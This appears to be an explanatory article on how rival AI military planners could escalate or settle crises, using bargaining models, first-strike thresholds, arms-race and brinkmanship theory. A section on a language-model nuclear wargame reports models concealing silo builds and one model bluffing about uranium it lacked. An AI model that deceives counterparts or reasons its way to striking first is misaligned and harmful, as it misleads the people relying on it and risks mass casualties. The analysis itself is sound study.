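# Escalation between rival AI strategic planners

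## What two planners bargain over, and why they might fight

A strategic planner is an AI system that chooses or recommends one side's moves in a conflict to achieve an objective that side has set. The objective includes how to weigh costs and partial success, so "hold the island" is a different objective from "hold as much of the island as is worth the losses." If two hostile states each rely on a planner, the best move for either state depends on what the other will do. A crisis between them can become a spiral, in which each side's move gives the other a reason to go further. It can also end in a settlement, or in a long armed standoff in which neither side moves.

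Most of the theory about which of these happens is older than modern AI. Political scientists and economists developed it to explain wars between governments, and they treated each government as a single actor with one fixed goal and a stable estimate of the odds. Real cabinets fit this description badly. A planner with a written objective might fit it better, though one built on a language model may not be very consistent either.

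AI planners that run a whole conflict are still mostly a prospect. In 2026, armed forces have software that drafts options for officers. In January, the US Department of War (2026) made AI agents a priority for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In July, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the US Army tried out COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates and compares courses of action. Its designers hope it will cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Officially, people still make the decisions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying in March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. China's official military newspaper gives much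 the same assurance, although Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the Chinese military can keep it. A commander who picks from a list that software drew up seconds earlier still decides, but only among the options the software generated.

### The bargaining range

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars happen when both sides know beforehand that fighting will harm them both. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree to the same outcome without fighting. Even if each side expected to gain more than it lost, that doesn't explain why they fought instead of making a deal.

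In his model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory, and x is the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses cA from fighting and B loses cB. War is therefore worth p − cA to A on average, so A prefers any settlement where x is above that. War is worth 1 − p − cB to B on average, and a settlement gives B 1 − x, so B prefers any settlement where x is below p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total loss from fighting.

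If p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15, A can expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.25, so any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off than a war would. At 0.6, for instance, each side gets its average winnings from a war without the losses from fighting.

Both sides prefer a settlement inside the range to war, but they want opposite ends of it, and the arithmetic doesn't determine where they will settle. In Fearon's simplest version, A seizes some territory and B must either accept the loss or fight to reverse it. If A knows all the numbers, A takes 0.75, and B accepts the loss because it would do no better by fighting. They avoid war, but B gets the worst settlement in the range.

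### Why rational sides miss the deal

Fearon found three logically sound explanations for war. One is private information that a side has reason to misstate. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, while B, who knows of a hole in A's air defenses, puts A's chance at 0.3. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war and will not accept less. B expects 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 and will leave A at most 0.45. No split is acceptable to both, which is always the case when the two sides' combined overconfidence exceeds their combined costs of war.

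Two fully rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so a gap like this means that one side knows something the other doesn't. Often the better-informed side can't close the gap by sharing what it knows. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and made no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence about the forces in the region. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining the war plan to them would have spoiled it.

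Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if one doesn't know how willing the other is to go to war. Suppose A doesn't know whether B's costs of fighting are 0.15 or 0.05. A could demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.75, which B will accept only if its costs are high. If A thinks high costs are 70 percent likely, and expects 0.5 from a war, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, slightly more than the safe 0.65. A therefore rationally demands 0.75 and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, since it would announce the same thing if they were high. It has to do something that a less determined side would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops, which can itself start the war.

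Better sensors and faster analysis might narrow honest disagreements about the odds, but rivals would still have reasons to bluff and conceal information. Knowing more about a rival also doesn't always reduce the risk of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

The second explanation is that a side may be unable to bind itself to keep a promise. No court enforces treaties between great powers, so a deal lasts only while both sides want to keep it. Suppose the territory yields benefits every year, each year's benefits count for nine-tenths as much as the previous year's, and the costs of war stay as above, measured against one year's benefits. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.9 next year and stay there. From next year on, A will be strong enough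 to demand 0.915 of the territory every year. The most A can offer B for keeping the peace now is the entire territory this year, which, together with the 0.085 B would keep each year afterward, is worth about 1.77 to B. Fighting now, while B still has a 40 percent chance of winning the territory permanently, is worth 3.85. Both sides would prefer a deal in which A promised to demand less later, but B fights because it can't rely on A to keep that promise.

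If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.65, B could get as much as 4.0 by waiting, and peace would be possible. The size and speed of the shift therefore affect whether the two sides can avoid war. Powell showed that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. A rising side can sometimes avoid war by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength, and Fearon interpreted the territorial "compensation" that European powers used to give one another as a way of doing this.

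The third explanation is a prize that the sides cannot divide. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share and over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. He thought this the weakest of the three explanations, because states can usually add money or another issue to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots. Powell looked more closely at drawing lots. If a fair draw gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6, A can expect 0.6 from the draw and 0.5 from war, while B can expect 0.4 from the draw and 0.25 from war. Both should prefer the draw. But once it is over, the loser holds nothing and could still expect 0.5 (if it is A) or 0.25 (if it is B) from fighting. An indivisible prize is therefore another case of a promise that the sides cannot make binding, so Powell counts only two basic explanations.

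War is possible under these conditions, but they do not predict which crises will end in one. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that they are necessary but not sufficient for war, so the outbreak of any particular war is partly a matter of chance. Likewise, the model can show that one pair of planners' objectives leaves more room for peace than another, but it cannot predict whether a particular crisis between planners will end in war.

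### What the objective does to the range

So far A and B have counted their own losses. A planner counts losses only if its objective does.

If A sets its planner to maximize A's share of the territory whatever the losses, cA is zero for that planner. The least it will accept rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the range of possible settlements, which ran from 0.5 to 0.75, now runs from 0.6 to 0.75. A's government may see this as an improvement, since B, if it knows about the change, can no longer hope that A will accept 0.55. But B can do the same, which lowers the top of the range from 0.75 to 0.6. With both planners ignoring costs, the range is the single point p, where each planner is indifferent between settling and fighting. If A's planner then puts A's chance of winning at 0.61 while B's puts it at 0.60, no settlement is acceptable to both. In a war, the soldiers and civilians on both sides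 would still bear the full 0.25 in costs. Fearon deliberately set aside wars in which leaders collect the gains while other people bear the losses. A planner whose objective leaves out those losses brings that problem back, even if the leaders themselves care a good deal about them.

The gap can arise by accident. In the model, the cost cA is the damage divided by what winning is worth. If officials tell a planner that the island is worth ten times as much as before, cA falls from 0.1 to 0.01. An official who writes that the island is vital to national survival, perhaps only for emphasis, therefore has nearly the same effect as one who writes that casualties do not matter.

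An objective under which only total victory counts is worse. If A's planner has this objective, any compromise is worth nothing to it, while war is still worth 0.5. The territory is then effectively indivisible, even though the border could be drawn anywhere. One such planner is enough to cause a war, because B could avoid war only by handing over everything, and B does better by fighting.

Many ordinary-sounding objectives fall between these cases. Suppose A's planner has to maximize the probability that A ends up with at least 80 percent of the territory. B will never concede more than 75 percent, so every settlement on offer counts as failure, and war, with its 60 percent chance of success, is the best plan available. If the target were 70 percent, B would concede that much to avoid a war, and the planner could be certain of success without one. Whoever set the target may not have known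 where B's limit lay. Fearon's result assumes that each side likes a sure half at least as well as a coin toss for all or nothing. He likened a leader who prefers the toss to a compulsive gambler, and a target set too high gives a planner the same preference.

Faithful planners are therefore not enough for peace. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong among several AI systems, notes that agents which serve their principals well can still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge. It adds that AI systems could also make peace easier by searching through many more possible settlements than human negotiators do and helping to monitor the one the parties choose. Whether a planner does any of that again depends on its objective. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some early evidence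 of this from a handful of wargames, in which AI players found ways out of a crisis until one side received an explicit goal.

An objective that gives heavy weight to losses widens the range. With cA at 0.3, A would settle for anything above 0.3. The wider range makes war less likely but a poor deal for A more likely, so a government might hesitate to write such an objective or to let its rival find out about it.

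### Two small games

The bargaining model shows what the sides could agree on. It is less useful when each side must move without knowing what the other is about to do, so game theorists use two small games for that situation. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the comparisons between payoffs matter, since their sizes are arbitrary.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed toward each other to see who swerves.

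| Chicken | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here each side should yield if the other will stand firm, and stand firm if the other will yield. Two outcomes are stable because one side yields and the other stands firm, but each side prefers the one in which the other yields. In a third stable outcome, both sides choose at random. With these payoffs, each stands firm one time in ten, and they collide one time in a hundred.

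The stag hunt comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. In a crisis, staying at one's post corresponds to holding fire.

| Stag hunt | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides like peace best, and neither gains by attacking a side that is holding fire. But if A thinks the chance that B will strike is above one in three, A does better to strike first. At least with these payoffs, a promise to hold fire is weak evidence of what a side will do, because a side that had already decided to strike would make the same promise. It would get 3 if its opponent holds fire and only 2 if its opponent strikes. So Fearon seems too quick to doubt that fear of a strike would trouble two states for long on the grounds that both want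 the same outcome and could simply talk.

Evidence that B is ready to fight gives A a reason to back down in Chicken but a reason to attack in the stag hunt. If B's planner has modeled the crisis as Chicken while A's planner has modeled it as a stag hunt, B may raise its alert level to show firmness and provoke the attack it meant to prevent.

Threats also differ in what they demand. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it. Compellence means using threats or force to make the other side do something or give something up. Suppose A holds 0.6 of the territory. If B threatens war to stop A from taking more, that is deterrence, and A can comply unnoticed by doing nothing. If A threatens war unless B hands over another 0.1, that is compellence. This threat needs a deadline, and B can comply only by visibly backing down.

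Both threats are weak because each side would do worse by fighting than by backing down. A already has 0.6 and expects only 0.5 from a war, so B has reason to doubt that A would go through with one. B would still have 0.3 if it gave up the extra tenth and expects only 0.25 from a war, so A has reason to doubt B as well. Both sides prefer every division in the bargaining range to fighting, so neither can credibly threaten a deliberate war over which one they settle on, unless it changes something first.

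The rivalry can take four courses, depending on what each planner changes or fears the other will change. In mutual preemption, each side attacks because it expects the other to attack very soon. In brinkmanship, one side deliberately raises a shared risk of disaster that neither fully controls, to make the other give way first. A commitment race begins when each side gains by binding itself to a threat before the other does, even if that means thinking less beforehand. Under stable deterrence, each side could still punish an attack after being hit, so neither gains by moving first.

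## Mutual fear of a first strike

The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, asked how two sides that both prefer peace, as in the stag hunt, could come to expect an attack from each other. He wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958) for the RAND Corporation, and it later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960.

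Schelling's chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. Even if he doesn't think that, he may suspect that the householder expects him to shoot, which would give the householder a reason to fire, and so on. Schelling saw the same problem in business partners who could each run off with the firm's money. He wanted to know whether a motive for attack that is too weak to act on by itself could grow as each side took account of the other's fear, even if both calculated correctly. AI planners may be less prone to panic than people, so it matters a good deal whether correct calculation alone could lead two of them to attack.

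### The strike threshold

Suppose peace is worth 0 to each side. A side that strikes while the other holds fire loses 40, since the victim is still capable of some retaliation. A side that holds fire while the other strikes loses 100. If both strike at once, each loses 70. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will strike.

If A strikes, its expected payoff is −70q − 40(1 − q), or −40 − 30q. If A holds fire, its expected payoff is −100q. Striking is better when 100q is greater than 40 + 30q, which means q is above 40/70, or about 57 percent.

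The same steps work for other numbers. Call the loss from striking alone F, the loss from being struck alone S, and the loss when both strike D. Then A does better to strike when

q > F / (F + S − D).

F is the loss from an unnecessary strike, and S − D is the added loss from holding fire when the other side attacks.

| Situation | Strike alone | Be struck alone | Both strike | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
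| Starting case | −40 | −100 | −70 | 57% |
| Cheap first strike | −10 | −100 | −70 | 25% |
| Second-strike forces on both sides | −70 | −75 | −70 | 93% |

If A could destroy most of B's weapons by striking first, it might lose only 10. The threshold then falls to 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent, which a planner reaches even if it thinks peace is three times as likely as an attack. In the last row, both sides have second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A side that strikes first now loses 70, and a side that waits and is attacked loses only 5 more. The threshold rises to 70/(70 + 5), or 93 percent.

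Second-strike forces change how sure a planner must be of an attack before striking is the better choice, but they don't eliminate the bad outcome in which both planners strike. In every row, a planner that is certain of an attack does better to strike, so if both are certain, both will strike and each will have been right about the other.

The planner's objective determines the losses in this formula. Halving every loss leaves the threshold unchanged, so a planner that is equally careless about all damage is no quicker to strike out of fear than a careful one. The danger is an objective that counts some losses but omits others. If officials tell a planner to protect their own cities but forget to mention the consequences of starting a war, such as lost allies or millions of dead on the other side, F shrinks while S stays large. The planner may then behave as in the second row, although its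 weapons belong in the first.

### Whether fear multiplies

So far q has been assumed without explanation. Schelling first tried to explain it by giving each side a known probability of attacking even when it should not, for example by mistake or because its real preferences differ from its apparent ones. In his example the threshold is 50 percent. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking wrongly, both hold fire, and the risk stays at 20 percent each. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defense. The error-prone side can foresee that, so it attacks deliberately as well.

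Schelling was surprised to find that fear didn't build up gradually, with each side's suspicion adding a little to the other's. War was certain if either of the two known risks was high enough by itself to justify an attack. Otherwise, thinking about the other side's thoughts added nothing, so a householder and a burglar who could both see that neither risk was over the limit would have no reason to shoot.

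He found the gradual build-up only after changing the assumptions. It appears if people shoot out of nervousness, since each one's nervousness then feeds the other's. It can also appear between two calm sides that rely on imperfect warning systems, which can miss a real attack or report a false one. With given equipment, a side can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A side that grows more worried about an attack will act on weaker evidence and so is more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival more reason to worry.

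Suppose the losses are those of the starting case, and each side's sensors raise an alarm on 95 percent of real attacks and on 1 percent of quiet days. If A thinks there is a 1 percent chance that B will attack today, an alarm raises A's estimate to 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0099), or 49 percent. That is below the threshold of 57 percent, so A ignores alarms. B is in the same position and ignores them too. Then an incident leads A to put the chance of attack at 2 percent. An alarm would now raise that to 66 percent, so A's planner will strike whenever an alarm sounds. B has not changed, but A will now attack it on one quiet day in a hundred. B's estimate of the chance of attack therefore doubles to about 2 percent, and an alarm would raise it to 66 percent, as it would for A.

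Schelling also noticed an effect in the other direction. If A launches on warning, a strike by B would nearly always meet a launch from A, and B would lose about 68 instead of 40. B's threshold therefore rises to almost 70 percent, which in this example is just enough to keep B from striking. A's new rule makes A both more dangerous and less tempting to attack, and which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

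Schelling thought that both sides would often gain by agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive. He saw little hope of enforcing such an agreement, because inspectors who can count a government's radars still can't easily check how sure it will want to be before it acts. He preferred steps that a rival can see, such as giving up some of one's own capacity for surprise or even paying to improve the rival's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. However, some technical advances in warning would lead each side to accept more false alarms than before and leave both worse off.

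### A small doubt about the other side's motives

In Schelling's model, each side knew the other's basic risk of attacking. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops that assumption and again produces a spiral, even without faulty sensors or nervousness. In its model, two governments each decide whether to build new weapons, without seeing what the other decides. The cost of building, c, differs between governments, and each knows only its own. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d. One that arms alone gains a small amount μ, minus the cost. If neither arms, both get 0.

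Nearly every government in the model would be happiest if nobody armed. The exceptions are those whose cost of arming is below μ, which arm whatever the other side does.

Suppose arming is worth 100 to a government if its rival arms (d) and 1 if its rival does not (μ), and the cost of arming is spread evenly between 0 and 80 across governments. Only one government in 80 has a cost below 1 and so arms whatever its rival does. If a rival arms with probability p, arming is the better choice for any government whose cost is below (1 − p) × 1 + p × 100. When p is 1.25 percent, that threshold is about 2.2, so 2.8 percent of governments arm. That raises p to 2.8 percent and the threshold to 3.8. After ten rounds of this reasoning half of all governments arm, and after fourteen they all do. Governments go through this reasoning before anyone has built anything. An arms race is the only stable outcome,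 even though each side knows that the other is almost certainly not the kind that would arm regardless.

Whether the chain runs to the end depends on how costs are spread. Let F(c) now stand for the probability that a government's cost is at most c. Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is certain, however small μ is, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost. They call this the multiplier condition. It means roughly that, for any government, enough others are slightly more willing to arm to frighten it into arming too. An even spread of costs satisfies the condition, but it fails if low costs are rare, as when F(c) is (c/80)². In that case, with μ raised to 9, about 1.3 percent of governments still always arm, but the chain can stop with fewer than 2 percent arming.

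Each government must also be unsure of the other's cost of arming. If everyone knows one government's cost, and it isn't unusually low, that government has no reason to arm unless its rival is one of the rare governments that always arm, and the rival knows this. The two costs must also be independent, or at least depend substantially on factors specific to each government.

In the model, governments can reduce this fear by talking, even though those that plan to arm also have reason to sound peaceful. Each government sends one message, Dove or Hawk, which is free to send and not binding. In one equilibrium, the messages still carry information. Governments with the lowest costs of arming say Dove and arm anyway. Those with fairly low costs say Hawk. Those with high costs, by far the largest group, say Dove sincerely. If both governments say Hawk, neither arms, because each has shown that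 it isn't the type that always arms. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, the sincere ones stay unarmed and risk that the other is lying.

A fairly tough government says Hawk, despite the arms races this causes, because it then always knows what its rival will do, and it cares most about not guessing wrong. A liar says Dove because that leaves more rivals unarmed. Once the Hawks have identified themselves, a sincere Dove faces few others that are likely to arm, which stops the chain. Baliga and Sjöström saw this kind of lying in the naval agreement that Hitler signed in 1935 and didn't intend to keep. They counted Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later reached arms agreements with it, among the Hawks.

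As governments that always arm become rarer, the chance of an arms race in this equilibrium approaches zero. With costs spread evenly and one government in 80 always arming, as above, solving the model's equations gives a 62 percent chance that neither side arms, about a 23 percent chance that one arms against a peaceful rival, and about a 15 percent chance that both arm. These odds are much better than a certain arms race, but an honest Dove sometimes stays unarmed while its rival arms. For the chance of mutual restraint to reach 95 percent, only about one government in 8,000 could always arm.

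The equilibrium also requires both sides to interpret the messages the same way. If each ignores what the other says, talk changes nothing, and this is also an equilibrium. Talk also doesn't help if the danger comes from a faulty warning system, or if striking first is so advantageous that most sides would attack even a rival they trusted. Baliga and Sjöström therefore warn against applying the arms-race result to war itself where the first-strike advantage is large.

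Baliga and Sjöström's later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2017), suggests when a rival's toughness is frightening. It studies two risk-averse sides bargaining over a contested resource. If conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, a side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression. Otherwise, it becomes less aggressive, as in the game of Chicken. Weapons that survive a first strike may therefore both raise the threshold and make a rival back down from a show of strength that might otherwise provoke an attack.

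### When a first-strike advantage does no harm

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions that together make a crisis completely stable, meaning that the probability of a nuclear exchange is zero, even if the side that strikes first does much better than its victim. Powell argued that people give too much weight to the first-strike advantage when they conclude from it that a serious enough crisis will end in war.

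The threshold doesn't depend only on the first-strike advantage. In the starting case, a side loses 60 less by striking first than by being struck first. Suppose those two losses stay the same, but the loss when both strike rises from 70 to 95, perhaps because most of a side's missiles would be hit before they could be launched. The first-strike advantage is still 60, but the threshold rises from 57 percent to 89 percent. Firing under attack now saves only 5, so fear of an attack gives a planner little reason to fire.

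One of Powell's assumptions was that only two nuclear superpowers face each other. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009), a book chapter on the same games, relaxes this assumption. With M superpowers, the crisis is completely stable if a side would strike only when it thought the chance of war was above (M − 1)/M, which is one half when there are two sides.

An informal argument leads to the same fraction. If only one side can be the first to strike, and A and B agree about the odds, then the chance that A starts the war and the chance that B does add up to at most 100 percent. At least one side therefore faces a chance of 50 percent or less that the other will start it. If that side's threshold for striking is above 50 percent, it holds fire. The other side can work this out, so it has no attack to fear and holds fire as well. With three powers, the three chances still add up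 to at most 100 percent, so at least one power faces a chance of no more than two in three that either of the others will start the war. For the argument to work, the threshold then has to be above two in three.

The starting case, at 57 percent, is stable by this test, and so is the case where both sides have second-strike forces. The test doesn't establish stability when a first strike would do little harm to the side that launches it. Adding a third nuclear power with the same losses would also make the starting case fail the test, because the threshold would then be 67 percent. Powell's conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a crisis that fails them may still end peacefully.

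Baliga and Sjöström found that a tiny doubt can make an arms race certain, while Powell found complete stability despite a large first-strike advantage. The results are compatible, since the arms race result assumes that neither side knows the other's preferences and that each decides without seeing the other's decision. The informal argument for the one-half rule assumes that both sides assign the same odds and that only one can strike first. If both can fire at the same moment, each can be sure that the other will, and the argument fails. It therefore matters a good deal whether a planner can see that its rival hasn't yet attacked and respond on the next move, or must commit without knowing what its rival has done.

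### Two fast planners

All of this work is about governments. If each side relies on software that optimizes quickly, the models stay the same, but the values of some variables change.

Faster AI planning could give A more time to check a warning, or less. In the warning example, one alarm left A's estimate of the probability of an attack at 49 percent. A second reading from an independent sensor would raise the estimate to about 99 percent if it confirmed the attack and lower it to about 5 percent if it didn't. A planner that interprets the first reading in seconds leaves more time for a second one. But if the rival's planner has also shortened the time between the first visible preparations and the strike, there may be no time for a second reading, and A would have to act on the 49 percent estimate or wait and risk the worst outcome.

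Fast planners may also decide more often. Schelling considered a version in which the two sides take turns and each has a small chance of attacking wrongly at every turn. A chance of one in a thousand adds up to about 10 percent over a hundred decisions and 63 percent over a thousand. Over a long enough series, the accumulated risk passes the threshold for attacking, and the side that moves first attacks at once because it calculates that the rival will probably blunder eventually. If the risk of error is instead fixed per day, the number of decisions made that day doesn't matter. Real software probably falls between these two cases, because some errors come from an unlucky output and could occur at any decision, while others come from a bad sensor or a mistaken instruction and last as long as it does.

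The two planners might also be alike, since two governments could buy systems from the same company or train them on much the same material. Suppose there is a probability k that B's planner will do whatever A's does, because it reasons in the same way from the same position. In the starting case, once k is above 30 percent, no degree of fear justifies a strike, since striking makes it too likely that both strike. This holds only if A's planner treats its own choice as evidence about B's. If it treats B's decision as fixed, the 57 percent threshold still applies. Decision theorists disagree about which way of reasoning is right.

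Similarity can also lead two planners to attack each other when both prefer peace. Baliga and Sjöström assume that each side's costs are independent of the other's. They contrast their model with one by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, in which both sides observe nearly the same situation, each with a small error. In that model, each side chooses the action that would be better if its rival were as likely to strike as not. Two similar planners would therefore hold fire if each preferred to strike only when the chance of being attacked exceeded 57 percent, but both would attack if that threshold were 25 percent.

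How well the planners estimate each other matters most when the threshold is low. If the true chance of an attack is 10 percent, an estimate of 30 percent starts a war when the threshold is 25 percent but not when it is 57 percent. Better estimates could also break the chain that makes an arms race certain, but only if B knew that A understood B's preferences, and A knew that B knew this. An accurate estimate that one side kept secret would not break it. Accurate estimates also would not prevent a war if the true chance of an attack were above the threshold.

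### Language models with secret launches

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) reports 54 matches in which language models played each other in a small war game with nuclear weapons. Fifteen models took part, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The game closely resembles a situation in which each side must commit without knowing what the other will do, but its scoring affects what the results can show about fear.

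Each side has a base on a 13-by-7 grid and sees only what is near its own units and buildings. In each turn, a model may take up to three actions, such as building a mine, moving a tank or attacking. A side can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by launching a nuclear strike. A launch requires a finished silo and 25 units of uranium, and a scout must already have found the enemy base. Neither side can see the other's uranium. Launches are secret and take effect at the end of the turn, after both sides have moved. If only one side has launched, it wins, but if both have, both lose.

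A win scores 3 points, a draw 1, and a defeat or mutual destruction 0.

| | Rival launches this turn | Rival does not launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch** | 0 | 3 |
| **Wait** | 0 | whatever the rest of the match brings, at most 3 |

Launching is never worse than waiting. If the rival launches, the score is 0 either way. If the rival waits, launching earns the highest score in the game immediately. Even a model that trusted its rival completely would do best to launch, so the strike threshold is effectively zero. Schelling's problem assumes that both sides prefer peace to a successful attack, which these scores rule out. A match that scored peace at 4, a nuclear win at 3, mutual destruction at 2 and defeat at 0 would have the payoffs of the stag hunt.

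Fear of an attack can also be a reason to make peace. Accepting a peace offer ends the match immediately with 1 point each. If a model has a peace offer and can also launch, launching earns 3 × (1 − q) points on average, where q is again the chance that the rival launches this turn. That is more than 1 when q is below two-thirds, so a model should accept the offer only if it thinks the chance of an attack is at least that high.

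A nuclear launch decided 46 of the 54 matches, or 85 percent, as the scoring would suggest. Ricci changed the rules several times, and in the first 18 matches the base was twice as hard to destroy with tanks. Of the 36 matches played under the later, more consistent rules, 28 (78 percent) ended in a nuclear launch, four in a tank victory, three in surrender to an ultimatum, and one in an agreed peace. Every launch came between turns 16 and 23, about as soon as the models had collected the uranium.

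The models sent 1,804 messages but accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers. Refusing was often sensible, because a ceasefire stops tanks for three turns but still allows a nuclear launch for 6 extra uranium, so it mainly protects the side that is closer to launching. Accepting an ultimatum gave the loser half a point, and models accepted 3 of 59. They were also less open about silos than about other things. They mentioned anything nuclear in 14 percent of the turns in which they built a silo, but announced new tanks 41 percent of the time. Ricci notes that this could be concealment or just forgetfulness.

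The only peace in the matches resulted from a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent GLM 5.2 a message claiming that it had 25 uranium and a working silo, and offering a choice between a draw and defeat. DeepSeek had 24 uranium. GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted the draw. Ricci calls this the only successful deterrence through communication in the matches, though a threat that makes the other side accept terms is compellence. Under the scoring, the draw was a poor result for DeepSeek, which was one unit short of a probable win worth three times as much.

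In all 46 nuclear matches, only the winner launched, and only once, so there was no retaliation or mutual destruction. Ricci first interpreted this as a failure of deterrence but withdrew that interpretation because the losers could not have known that a launch was under way. A loser could have launched in the same turn only by happening to become ready at the same time. Ricci keeps a weaker finding, that no losing model launched as a precaution, even if it had a silo. That also seems to imply little, because a silo without enough uranium can't fire, and a loser that had been fully ready could have won by launching a turn earlier. Under these rules, a launch out of fear would look the same as a launch to win.

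Ricci acknowledges other limits. Each model played between three and 15 matches, the pairings weren't balanced, and no match was repeated to see how much was luck. The instructions told each model to destroy the enemy base and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw, which probably pushed the models toward attacking. They also advised scouting early and sending tanks forward, and Ricci removed this advice only afterward. Two of the competing models helped with the analysis.

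The latest version of the game has a signal that warns a player of an enemy launch, but only if the player can see an enemy silo at that moment. Only two matches used this version, and the signal never fired. Ricci proposes testing the signal next. Under the present scoring, a model that received the warning and was able to launch would score 0 whether or not it retaliated. If models retaliated anyway, and their rivals expected them to, launching against a ready opponent that could see the silo would score 0, and waiting would become the better choice.

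## Raising the risk of disaster to make the other side yield

If both sides have second-strike forces, neither gains by attacking first, but they still disagree about who should have the territory. Neither can settle the dispute by threatening a deliberate nuclear war, because both know that carrying out the threat would ruin the side that made it. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asked why the two arsenals don't then cancel out, leaving neither side able to put more pressure on its rival than the rival can put on it.

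Schelling argued in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance," a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, that a side that would never choose a disaster can still take steps that might lead to one, and keep taking them until the other side gives way. He gave the example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither will believe that the other is going to jump, but one of them can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both. In Powell's chapter *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* (1990), the steps still get their effect from the risk of a massive nuclear attack, though nobody threatens to launch one on purpose.

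In a crisis, a side might raise the risk of nuclear war by putting bombers in the air, sailing warships close to its rival's, or starting a small war. Any of these could lead to a nuclear exchange through a false alarm, a collision or an officer's mistake. (One experiment with language models simulates such accidents by replacing some of the model's moves with more escalatory ones.) The threat is believable because a side only has to be willing to risk a nuclear war.

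Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to limit what the Soviet Union could do. Some scholars counted the officials' great reluctance to use the risk this way as evidence against the theory. Powell replies that the theory predicts reluctance, since a side raises the risk only if it is even more reluctant to back down. This seems right, but it also means that caution in a crisis is weak evidence for or against the theory.

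### The highest risk worth running

Suppose that winning is worth W to a side, yielding is worth L, and disaster is worth −D. Let r be the total risk of disaster that the side must run to win, and suppose that the rival is certain to give way if disaster doesn't come first. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r)W − rD on average. This is at least as good as yielding when

r ≤ (W − L) / (W + D).

Powell calls the highest such risk the side's resolve.

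| Situation | W | L | D | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 10 | 0 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Prize worth twice as much | 20 | 0 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Yielding is itself a loss | 10 | −10 | 100 | 18.2% |
| Disaster counted at half its cost | 10 | 0 | 50 | 16.7% |

The third row might describe a side that would have to give up something it already holds. It tolerates twice the risk of a side that wants the same prize but loses nothing by backing down, which is one reason deterrence tends to be easier than compellence. In the last row, the prize is unchanged, but halving D has the same effect as doubling W.

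### Known and hidden limits

If each side knows the other's limit, the side with the lower limit does better to yield at once, and neither side runs any risk. Suppose A will tolerate a 9.1 percent risk of disaster and B 16.7 percent. B is willing to go further than A, so if A pushed, it would run a risk and still have to yield. Powell points out that the sides don't need to know the exact limits, as long as both know whose is higher.

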